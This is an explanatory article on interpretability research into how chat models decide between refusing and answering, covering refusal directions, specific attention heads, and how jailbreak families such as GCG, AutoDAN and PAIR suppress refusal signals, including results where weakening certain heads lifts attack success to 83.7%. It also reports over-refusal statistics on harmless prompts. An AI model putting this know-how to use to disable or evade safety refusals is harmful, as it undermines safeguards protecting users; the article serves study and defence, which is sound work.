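# The Components Inside Language Models That Decide Between Refusing and Answering

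## How a chat model begins a refusal or an answer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Companies turn these networks into chat models by training them further on conversations. Part of that training teaches the model to decline requests that could lead to harm, but it should still help with nearly everything else. Researchers call a declined request a refusal, or an over-refusal if the request was harmless. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer to a request the model would ordinarily refuse.

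Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside neural networks, look for the parts of a model that determine whether it refuses or answers. Their experiments require access to every intermediate value, so they mostly use models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families.

### From the request to the last prompt token

One user might ask a chat model for detailed instructions for breaking into someone's house, and another for three health benefits of yoga. Software first splits each request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,669 entries, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The software then places the request in a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's turn begins and ends. A chat model only continues a sequence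 of tokens, according to Hugging Face's software documentation, *Chat templates*. In many models, the template ends with a header that opens the assistant's turn, so a reply is the natural continuation.

The burglary prompt and the yoga prompt therefore end in the same tokens. Each position in the sequence can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. The output at that position also determines the first token of the reply, so the information that distinguishes the two prompts must reach that position before the model produces the token.

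The template therefore does more than format the conversation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) focuses its analysis on the template tokens that follow the request. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted the assistant header again partway through a reply. Activations at the header separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly than activations at the last word the model had written. In reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, the corresponding position is just before the first word of the visible answer.

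### What each layer adds

Inside the model, each token starts as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen3-8B. Every layer makes two additions to it:

yᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector of token *i* as it enters the layer, yᵢ is the same vector after the attention layer has added its output, and xᵢ′ is the vector that goes on to the next layer. The equations leave out some rescaling steps. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call any part of the model that adds to it a component.

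An attention layer consists of attention heads that work in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a head as two linked operations. The first assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one. The second transforms the vectors at those positions and adds their weighted sum to the vector at the current position. The words "break into" can influence the vector at the end of the prompt only through attention. Papers label heads by layer and number, so L21H14 is head 14 in layer 21.

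After heads move information between tokens, the MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. It compares the vector with a large set of learned patterns, and each pattern that matches adds a learned output vector in proportion to the match. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 1,152 heads.

### From the final vector to the first word

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to produce one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The ratio of any two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits.

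Suppose the burglary prompt gives "Sorry" a logit of 14 and "Sure" a logit of 12, and all other tokens score too low to matter. The gap of 2 makes "Sorry" about 7.4 times as likely as "Sure", with a probability of 88%. If some change inside the model moves both logits to 13, each token has a probability of 50%. If the change instead lowers "Sorry" to 12 and raises "Sure" to 14, the probability of "Sorry" falls to 12%. Many experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token, so the reply switches from "Sorry" to "Sure" as soon as "Sure" has the higher logit.

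Every component adds its output to the same vector, and a matrix multiplication turns that vector into logits, so the logits can be split into a sum with one term for each head, each MLP layer and the original token. Researchers can use this split, called direct attribution, to work out, for example, that one head raised the logit for "Sorry" by 0.8 and lowered the logit for "Sure" by 0.3. The split is exact only if the rescaling before the final multiplication is treated as a constant.

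Real models begin refusals and answers in several ways, so researchers group the opening tokens. Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens that typically begin a model's refusals and take the log-odds of the total. For Gemma 2B, the single token "I" separated harmful from harmless prompts well, because the model's refusals nearly always began with "I cannot" or similar. This shortcut can fail because helpful replies can also start with "I", as in "I'm happy to help". Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, instead score a set of refusal tokens against a set of compliance tokens, extending the "Sorry" and "Sure" comparison to longer lists. They can also apply this score to the residual stream at intermediate layers.

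Refusals begin so uniformly that a whole reply can be studied through its first word. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma 7B with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The opening also affects the rest of the reply. Versions of these models without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made each reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot", those shares fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. In the safety-trained models, starting replies with harmful text raised the share from near zero to over 50%.

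### Base and instruct models, harmful and harmless prompts

A base model has been through only pretraining, the long stage in which it learns to predict text (36 trillion tokens of it for Qwen3). An instruct model is the same network after further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The two share an architecture and most of their knowledge, so comparing them is the clearest way to find out what safety training changed. Weng and colleagues compared 18 such pairs.

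Base models already refuse many harmful requests before chat training. The 2024 post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. Commenters pointed out that the makers of Qwen and Gemma filter their pretraining data, and that recent data may contain the output of older chatbots. These factors cannot fully explain the refusals, because LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests. However, in many of its refusals, LLaMA 1 claimed that it did not understand or was unable to comply, rather than declining because the request was harmful.

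Testing an instruct model only on harmful prompts would be misleading, because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base version of Gemma-2-9B on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Harmful answers to one set of harmful prompts fell from 72.1% to 0.0%, but refusals on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 0.4% to 31.6%.

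Researchers use the harmless prompts as a baseline, because a component that makes "Sorry" more likely by the same amount on every prompt is not responding to harm. They measure a component, or the whole residual stream, on both harmful and harmless prompts and study the difference. The difference between the average activations on the two sets is called the refusal direction.

The results depend heavily on how well the harmful and harmless prompts match. Arditi and colleagues drew 128 harmful prompts from collections of dangerous requests and 128 harmless ones from a general instruction set, with tasks such as writing a speech or parsing a sentence. Those sets differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in harm. *The Safety Operator* (2026) instead uses 200 generated pairs in which both requests share a subject and its key nouns, are 12–14 words long and open with a direct command. Some of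 the harmless requests are close enough to harmful that models refuse 18–20% of them.

Matching the prompts does not separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues also discarded harmful prompts that the model did not seem likely to refuse, and harmless prompts that it did seem likely to refuse. This gives a clean contrast, but harmfulness and likely refusal always occur together in the remaining prompts. A component that behaves differently on the two sets may register the harm or produce the refusal, and the comparison alone is not enough to determine which.

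### How researchers score a refusal

Researchers who alter a component also need a way to tell whether the reply changed. The easiest is to search the reply for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues use a list of twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and count a reply as a refusal if any of them appears anywhere in it. Researchers can instead use a classifier trained to detect refusals or harmful text, or a judge model, which is a general language model prompted to rate the reply. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer.

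Phrase matching and harm detection measure different things, and Arditi and colleagues give examples where their results differ. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an altered Llama-3 70B agreed to help and then explained that the Earth is round. Phrase matching counts this reply as a non-refusal because it contains no stock refusal phrase, yet nothing in it is harmful. An altered Qwen 72B opened with "As an AI language model, I cannot" but went on to outline the intrusion the user had asked about. Phrase matching scores that reply as a refusal, while the harm classifier correctly flagged it as harmful. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), outright refusal is only one of three kinds of safe reply that trained models typically give to harmful prompts.

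Apologies can also sway models used as judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judge models which of two replies was safer, when the only difference was an apology at the start of one. The right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 points, and most of the others also preferred it, though Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49. When the judges compared replies from two different models, which is closer to ordinary use, adding an apology changed the result by at most 15 points.

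The choice of scoring method can change a study's conclusions. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight scoring methods on the same 1,040 replies to an automated jailbreak attack, which one of the researchers had also labelled by hand. The hand labels counted 48 successes. Phrase matching missed 7 of these and counted 27 replies that the annotator had rejected. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 and added 45, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A judge model given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer matched the hand labels most closely. Two of the methods led to opposite conclusions about which of two Llama models was easier to attack, although the hand labels showed hardly any difference.

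The same comparison is somewhat reassuring about experiments on model internals. Wan and colleagues also scored replies from models whose refusal direction they had removed. All eight scoring methods put the success rate of this removal 58 to 91 points above that of the jailbreak attack. An effect that large shows up under any reasonable scoring method, but a difference of three or four points between two components may not.

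A harm classifier can't measure over-refusal, because a refusal and an answer to a harmless request are both harmless. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a classifier to measure attack success and phrase matching to measure over-refusal.

### Two senses of "deep"

The literature uses "deep" in two unrelated senses. The first is position in the stack of layers, where later or deeper layers are nearer the output. Researchers give depth as a layer number or, to compare models of different sizes, as a share of all layers, so layer 27 of 36 is three quarters of the way up. Nguyen and colleagues use "late" in this sense when they report that the causal effects on refusal peak late in all the models they trained.

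The effect of safety training also depends on position in the reply. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of base and safety-trained models along harmful answers, and found that the two differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this shallow safety alignment, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as normal in current models. This is compatible with the finding about layers, because safety training can act mostly on the first few words of a reply and do so through layers near the top of the stack. Both descriptions apply at the last prompt token.

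At that token, over a thousand heads and a few dozen MLP layers have each contributed to the difference between the logits for "Sorry" and "Sure". Direct attribution measures each component's direct effect on those two logits, but it misses components that work by changing what later ones do. To find those, researchers have to intervene. In ablation, they remove a component's output and check whether the model still refuses. In patching, they replace its activation on a harmful prompt with its activation on a harmless one, or the reverse. A head can have a large effect in one of these tests and almost none in another.

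## Refusal and affirmation heads found from the words they promote

Direct attribution needs only an ordinary run of the model, so researchers can use it to score every head and MLP layer at once. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) used it to find the components that most favour refusal or affirmation, then measured how jailbreaks change their output. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was a first version of the work, posted as a preprint. Both versions cover five open chat models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 billion, and two sizes of Vicuna 1.5, which is Llama 2 fine-tuned on conversations.

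### From a probe to a score for each component

The method starts with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. He and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from the widely used AdvBench collection and had GPT-4 rewrite each one as a harmless request on the same subject. For example, "How to steal personal information" became "how to protect personal information". They recorded the residual stream at the last token of every prompt, at each layer, and trained probes on 70% of the pairs, leaving 60 for testing.

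They used three kinds of probe to make sure the results did not depend on one design. A linear probe learns a weight for each number in the vector. A cluster probe finds the centres of the harmful and harmless activations and assigns a new prompt to the nearer one. A PCA probe finds the direction along which the activations vary most and splits the prompts at a threshold along it. In Llama-2-7B, all three approach 99% accuracy from around layer 10.

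Each probe also gives a direction in activation space that points from harmful to harmless. For the cluster probe, this direction runs from one centre to the other, so it is the refusal direction with its sign reversed. To see which words the direction corresponds to, He and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from inside the model by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into logits, then lists the tokens that score highest.

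For the cluster probe, the harmless end of the direction gives "Sure" and "certain", and the harmful end gives "I", "cannot" and "Sorry". The PCA probe gives similar lists. The linear probe is slightly more accurate than the other two, but its lists are mostly fragments such as "TL" and "ferrer", though "Yes" appears at one end and "not" at the other. A classifier can use any feature that separates the two sets of prompts, including features unrelated to how the reply begins.

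The top token at each end of the direction becomes the target for attribution. The pair is "Sorry" and "Sure" for Llama-2-7B, and "Unfortunately" and "Title" for Vicuna-7B. "Title" could open an essay, but it isn't a general sign of agreement. The selection also seems less mechanical than this rule suggests, since "Sorry" is only fourth in the published list for the cluster probe and isn't in the top five for the other probes. However, those lists may come from a different layer than the targets.

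Each component then receives a refusal score:

rs(c) = F_c(x) · u₋ − F_c(x) · u₊

Here F_c(x) is the vector that component *c* adds to the residual stream on prompt *x*, u₋ is the column of the output matrix for the refusal token, and u₊ is the column for the affirmation token. Each product is the amount the component adds to one token's logit, so a positive score favours refusal and a negative score favours affirmation. He and colleagues averaged the score over harmful prompts to find refusal components and over harmless prompts to find affirmation components.

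To choose how many components to keep, the last step sorts the scores from lowest to highest, finds the largest gap between consecutive scores, and keeps every component above that gap.

A toy model shows how the steps fit together. Suppose its residual stream holds only two numbers, and the output matrix has the column (2, −1) for "Sorry" and (−1, 2) for "Sure". Four components add the following vectors on a harmful prompt:

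| Component | Vector added | Added to "Sorry" | Added to "Sure" | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Head B | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| MLP C | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Head D | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

For head A, the logit for "Sorry" rises by 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.9, and the logit for "Sure" changes by 0.5 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.3. The four heads' scores add up to 1.2, which makes "Sorry" about 3.3 times as likely as "Sure". From lowest to highest, the scores are −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 1.2 (head A), with gaps of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. Only head A counts as important for refusal, because the largest gap is just below its score.

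The rule depends on how the scores are spread, not their size. If head B scored 0.8, the largest gap would be below it, and the rule would keep both heads. If head D scored −2, the largest gap would be between D and C, and the rule would label C important for refusal even though its score is zero. The rule works well only when the clearest outlier is at the end of the range being studied. It probably had little influence on the published results, because He and colleagues identified the same components in the preprint by simply taking the highest-scoring ones.

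### The heads in Llama-2-7B and Vicuna

Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. L21H14 contributes most to refusal on harmful prompts, and L26H04 contributes most to affirmation on harmless ones. Of the MLP layers, layer 22 has the largest effect, and it favours affirmation. No single MLP layer adds much to refusal on harmful prompts. Weng and colleagues found that late MLP layers write refusal into the residual stream, which is compatible with this result because many small contributions can add up to a large one.

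Components before about layer 20 have little direct effect on either token. The logit lens shows a similar pattern when He and colleagues apply it to the whole residual stream. For harmless prompts, words such as "Sure" appear from around layer 18, while harmful prompts produce refusal words. In early layers, most of the words the lens produces are meaningless.

They also applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. On harmful prompts, L21H14 most strongly promotes "ap", "sorry", "orry" and "forg", which look like pieces of "apologize", "sorry" and "forgive". On harmless prompts, it promotes "Hi", "Cong", "Hello" and "welcome". L26H04 promotes "abstract", "Introduction", "object" and "about" on harmless prompts, and apparently unrelated tokens such as "tags" and "unas" on harmful ones.

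The word "sorry" is weak evidence here, because the method selected L21H14 for raising "Sorry" over "Sure". The greetings are more informative, since they suggest that L21H14 promotes polite openings in general and that the content of the request affects which kind. The words from L26H04 are typical of the start of a document and do not express agreement. The name "affirmation head" therefore describes L26H04's effect on the gap between two logits better than it describes the words the head promotes.

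In Vicuna-7B, the refusal head is again L21H14 and the affirmation head is again L26H04. The two 13B models also share a pair, L31H35 for refusal and L37H37 for affirmation. He and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning has minimal impact on the core refusal circuit. The heads in the two 7B models match even though the models were scored with different pairs of tokens. However, the Llama 2 chat models and Vicuna 1.5 start from the same pretrained weights, so they are not independent cases. These heads may have acquired their roles during pretraining, which a test on the base models could settle.

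Vicuna-7B is less robust to jailbreaks than Llama-2-7B, even though the two models share the same heads. The seven jailbreaks in the study succeed on 23–41% of AdvBench requests with Llama-2-7B and on 44–68% with Vicuna-7B. Without a jailbreak, the rates are 0% for Llama-2-7B and 3% for Vicuna-7B.

### How jailbreaks change the two signals

The seven jailbreaks come from five families: gradient-based (GCG), evolutionary (AutoDAN and GPTFuzz), demonstration-based (DeepInception), rule-based (ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon) and multi-agent (PAIR). For each one, He and colleagues divided the affirmation head's output by its average on harmless prompts, and the refusal head's output by its average on plain harmful prompts. A value of 1 means that the head's output equals that average.

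The table gives the affirmation head's value first and the refusal head's value second, rounded to two decimals.

| Prompts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 / −0.08 | 1.00 / 0.06 | 1.00 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.11 |
| Harmful | −0.02 / 1.00 | −0.15 / 1.00 | −0.34 / 1.00 | 0.16 / 1.00 | −0.08 / 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.60 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.73 |
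| AutoDAN | 0.02 / 0.76 | 0.03 / 0.66 | 0.08 / 0.83 | 0.47 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.11 / 0.87 | 0.46 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.67 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 0.70 | 0.99 / 0.11 | 1.00 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.71 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.97 / 0.35 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.29 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 / 0.48 | 0.91 / 0.27 | 0.96 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.54 / 0.87 |
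| PAIR | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.99 |

He and colleagues conclude from these results that all the jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal and enhance the affirmation signal. The claim about affirmation holds in all 35 combinations of jailbreak and model, although the change is sometimes tiny. With AutoDAN, the affirmation head's value in Llama-2-7B rises only from −0.02 to 0.02.

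The claim about refusal is too strong, because a jailbreak can evidently succeed while the main refusal head is fully active. In Llama-2-7B, GCG and PAIR both leave the refusal head at 0.9997, and He and colleagues note the lack of a decrease when they discuss GCG. Across the table, the refusal head stays within 2% of its normal value in 8 of the 35 combinations, and in two of those it rises very slightly. It stays above 0.85, their threshold for strong activation, in 13 of the 35.

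He and colleagues write that DeepInception completely suppresses the refusal head in Llama-2-7B, but in that passage they give the head's value as 0.9997. This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.0997, which appears in their table and a later passage and fits the description.

The row for harmless prompts shows a weakness in how the refusal heads were chosen. On harmless requests, the refusal head still produces 56% of its normal refusal signal in Llama-3-8B and 43% in Vicuna-7B. The selection used only harmful prompts, so it had no harmless baseline to exclude such heads. The Llama-2-7B head easily passes this check, with a value slightly below zero on harmless prompts.

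In Llama-2-7B, the three jailbreaks that shift the two heads furthest toward affirmation (DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon) also have the highest success rates, between 36% and 41%. This would be expected if the two heads largely determined the outcome. In Vicuna-7B, however, the order almost reverses. DeepInception produces by far the largest shift but succeeds on 49% of requests, while CodeChameleon succeeds on 68%, although it does not change the refusal head and raises the affirmation head only to 0.50. Seven jailbreaks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the Vicuna result suggests that other components matter at least as much.

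The output of MLP layer 22 in Llama-2-7B varies across jailbreak attacks in a similar way. ReNeLLM shifts it furthest away from refusal, followed by DeepInception, CodeChameleon and GCG. With AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, the layer pushes toward refusal.

### Probe readings, direct answers and replies that refuse first

He and colleagues also ran their probes on the jailbreak prompts. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classify ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception prompts as harmless at every layer, and AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmless in the early layers but harmful by the end. The early classifications mean little, because the probes become reliable only around layer 10. Even in later layers, a harmless classification may partly reflect the text that a jailbreak adds around the request, because the probes learned from plain requests.

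To compare the probes with the heads, they defined an activation shift for each jailbreak prompt *x*:

ΔA = [S₊(x) − S₊(X₊)] + [S₋(X₋) − S₋(x)]

S₊ and S₋ are the outputs of the affirmation and refusal heads, and X₊ and X₋ are the harmless and harmful prompt sets. The averages over these sets are constants, so the correlation depends only on S₊(x) − S₋(x). In the table's units, this difference is 0.90 for DeepInception in Llama-2-7B and −0.74 for AutoDAN.

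The shift correlates with the probability the probe assigns to "harmless". The coefficients are 0.79 for Llama-2-7B, 0.77 for Llama-2-13B, 0.67 for Llama-3-8B, 0.64 for Vicuna-7B and 0.72 for Vicuna-13B (0.71 in the appendix), all with p-values below 0.001. If the p-values come from the standard correlation test, coefficients of this size imply only about 15 to 30 prompts per model.

Some of this agreement follows from the method. The two tokens that define the head scores came from the probe's direction, and the heads write into the same residual stream that the probe reads, so the two measurements would probably correlate even if neither head influenced the reply. He and colleagues similarly note that a probe's high accuracy does not show that the model relies on the separation when it refuses.

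The correlation has exceptions. Some jailbreak prompts lead to a direct answer, while others lead to a reply that begins with a refusal and then provides the harmful content, often after a word like "However". Among prompts with the same activation shift, the probe gives much higher harmfulness scores to those that lead to an initial refusal. The two heads therefore cannot fully account for how the reply opens.

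GCG and PAIR are another example. Their average head values in Llama-2-7B are nearly identical, at 0.98 for affirmation and 1.00 for refusal. But the logit lens gives different results for He and colleagues' example prompts. For the GCG prompt, "Sure" and "Sorry" are both among the top five tokens, and "Sure" is well ahead in the last few layers. For the PAIR prompt, refusal words stay on top from the middle layers to the end, and no affirmative words appear. These single prompts may differ from the averages, but other components could also be affecting whether the model refuses or answers.

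He and colleagues tracked the heads and the probe reading token by token through whole replies. On a harmless prompt, the affirmation head stays active throughout and the refusal head shows little activity. On a harmful prompt, the refusal head is strongly active over the first few tokens, while the model writes something like "Sorry, I cannot". A DeepInception prompt that gets a direct answer produces much the same pattern as the harmless prompt.

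Their AutoDAN example begins like the harmful prompt, with the refusal head active, the probe reading negative (the harmful side), and the model writing a refusal. After some tokens, the refusal head's activity fades, the probe reading stops being negative, and the model starts to provide what the jailbreak asked for. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

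The plots for whole replies show one representative prompt per jailbreak, so they illustrate the pattern but don't establish how common it is. The score is also harder to interpret in the middle of a reply, because "Sorry" and "Sure" are plausible next words at the last prompt token but unlikely ones halfway through a sentence. There, the score only measures how far a head's output points toward one word and away from the other.

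### Why direct attribution favours late layers

He and colleagues describe the averaged refusal score as a component's causal effect, but it is a breakdown of the final logits in an unaltered run. The evidence for L21H14 and L26H04 comes only from attribution, because neither *JailbreakScope* nor *JailbreakLens*, appendices included, reports an experiment that switches off either head and checks whether the model still refuses. He and colleagues also suggest a possible defence, which is to retrain only the components they identified, but they do not test it.

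Direct attribution can miss a head's effect on later heads. Suppose that in the toy model, head A depends on head B in an earlier layer and adds nothing when B is removed. Removing A lowers the total refusal score from 1.2 to 0, which leaves "Sorry" and "Sure" tied. Removing B eliminates both its own 0.3 and A's 1.2, so the total falls to −0.3 and the reply begins with "Sure". Head B has the larger effect on the reply, but direct attribution gives it a quarter of head A's score.

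This problem grows with the number of layers above a component. The last MLP layer has no layers after it, so its direct effect is its whole effect. A head in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B can influence the output through 29 further layers, and direct attribution ignores all of this indirect influence.

The method also adds to the imbalance by scoring only what a component writes at the last prompt token. A head that detects the danger earlier, at the words "break into", scores zero for that work, even if later heads pass the information on.

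Early components also need not write in a form that the output matrix can translate into words. A component in layer 5 might use a direction unrelated to "Sorry" or "Sure" to record that a request is dangerous, and later layers could convert this into words. The logit lens's unreadable results in early layers are consistent with this. The small direct effects before layer 20 therefore show where the refusal words enter the residual stream, but they are little evidence of where the model decides to refuse.

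A component's score can also be misleading when later components remove what it wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) documented this in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 together erased about 91% of the output of L0H2, a head in the first layer. Direct attribution showed that the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution to the logits.

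Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts on which L0H2 appeared to support the correct next word. One mentioned a cupboard, and the next word was "bottom". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score stayed the same, so it could not have been using the prompt to choose the word. The same replacement strongly changed the scores of four other high-scoring heads. They recommend testing varied prompts and combining direct attribution with patching. Their evidence concerns one head in a very small model, but ten layers follow L21H14 in Llama-2-7B, and He and colleagues did not check how much of its output remains after those layers.

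Better scoring does not remove the preference for late layers. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, used a more careful formula:

A(c) = (γ ⊙ x_c / s) · (ū_R − u_a)

Here x_c is the component's output, ū_R is the average output-matrix column for a set of refusal tokens, and u_a is the column for the first meaningful word of the model's answer to a matched harmless prompt. The scale *s* and the learned weights γ account for the final rescaling step, which the formula in *JailbreakScope* omits. Every component shares the same *s* on a single prompt, so dividing by it does not change their ranking, but applying γ can. Frank also subtracts each component's score on the matched prompt as a baseline.

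Late heads still dominate the ranking by direct attribution. Of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, L35H25, in the last layer, ranked first on 24 pairs of politically sensitive and neutral prompts. L17H17, which Frank's interventions suggest is a trigger for refusal, ranked 149th, and it fell to 292nd on a larger set of 120 pairs. It accounted for less than 1% of the direct attribution. The top of the ranking was not very stable either. When Frank repeatedly resampled the prompts, the overlap between top-ten lists was 0.66, where 1 means identical lists.

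Causal experiments on Llama-2-7B also show important heads in much earlier layers. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) traced the refusal direction at layer 14 back to the heads that contribute to it. They compared 378 harmful requests that the model refused with jailbroken versions that it answered. In 20 heads, mostly in layers 0–3, the jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal. In another 19, mostly in layers 5–12, the signal was stronger with the jailbreaks than with the plain requests.

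When Yin and colleagues weakened the refusal signal in the 20 suppressed heads, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from about 0% to 83.7%. The same change in 20 random heads raised it to 10.2%. They pushed the heads' output away from refusal instead of removing it, so the result may overstate how much the model normally depends on these heads. Still, heads in layers where direct attribution finds almost nothing can have a very large effect on refusal. The heads that stay active also make the GCG and PAIR results less surprising, because a jailbreak can work by disrupting some refusal components while leaving others, such as L21H14, fully active.

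Because this search works backward from layer 14, it covers only components below that layer and cannot find L21H14 or L26H04, however important they may be. Direct attribution, by contrast, favours components close to the output. Much of the apparent disagreement about depth comes from these differences in method.

Other causal searches in Llama-2-7B do not settle the question. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used patching and found the most influential heads in layers 15–17 and 25–27, while researchers who switched off heads one at a time singled out head 26 in layer 2. Switching off L21H14 would be the most direct test of its role, but a small effect would be hard to interpret, because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer caused a later one to partly compensate by increasing its own effect on the output.

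## Switching heads off to see which ones refusal needs

Direct attribution can't show whether a model would still refuse without a particular head. To find out, researchers replace the head's output and run the rest of the model. The outcome depends heavily on the replacement they use.

### Necessary and sufficient components

The simplest way to switch off a head is to replace its output with zero. This method, zero ablation, removes everything the head would have added, including information unrelated to harm. As *reward-lens* (2026) notes, it also pushes the model's activations outside their normal range, so a change in the reply may partly reflect general disruption. Mean ablation instead replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts, which removes only what varies from one prompt to the next.

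Patching is more selective than ablation because the choice of prompts determines what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations. In its example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model handle the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian translation shows which parts track the language.

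Researchers can patch activations between a harmful and a harmless prompt in either direction. If they copy a head's activation from the harmless prompt into the run on the harmful one and the refusal stops, the head's normal activation was necessary for the refusal. If they copy the activation from the harmful prompt into the harmless run and the model starts to refuse, that activation was sufficient to cause refusal. A component can pass one test and fail the other.

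Suppose heads A and B each detect harm, and a later head C uses their outputs to produce the refusal. The table, adapted from an example by Heimersheim and Nanda, shows which heads each test finds when researchers patch one head at a time.

| How C works | Necessary for refusing the harmful prompt | Sufficient for refusing the harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only if both A and B detect harm | A, B and C | C |
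| Refuses if either A or B detects harm | C | A, B and C |

If C needs both signals, removing A stops the refusal, but supplying A alone does nothing. If either signal is enough, supplying A causes a refusal, but removing A changes nothing because B is still active. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could therefore miss both detectors.

C passes both tests in both circuits, although it detects nothing itself. Its activation on the harmful prompt already includes the results from A and B. A late component can therefore be sufficient for refusal even if much earlier components detect the harm.

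*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets four conditions for strong evidence: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples. Most experiments on refusal meet only some of these conditions.

### The search that found head 26 in layer 2

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, searched for heads that refusal depends on in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. They ablated one head at a time and gave each a Safety Head Important Score, or Ships:

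Ships(q, h) = D_KL(p ‖ p′) = Σₜ p(t) ln[p(t) / p′(t)]

Here p(t) is the probability of next token *t* after harmful request *q* in the original model, and p′(t) is its probability with head *h* ablated. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

The score measures the size of a change but not its direction. In the earlier example, "Sorry" has a probability of 88% and "Sure" has 12%. A head scores 0.33 if ablating it makes the two equally likely, and 1.52 if ablating it swaps their probabilities. But a head also scores 0.13 if ablating it raises "Sorry" to 98%, which makes the model more likely to refuse.

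A head could score highly because ablating it changes the wording of a refusal from "Sorry" to "I cannot". Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that any departure from the usual distribution suggests a shift toward answering. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) restates Ships as the average fall in the probability of refusal, which would avoid the problem but is a different measure from the original.

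To check the scores, Zhou and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring head for each harmful request and generated replies. The average attack success rate over three sets of requests rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna-7B. The ablated head could differ between requests, so these rates don't measure the effect of removing one fixed head.

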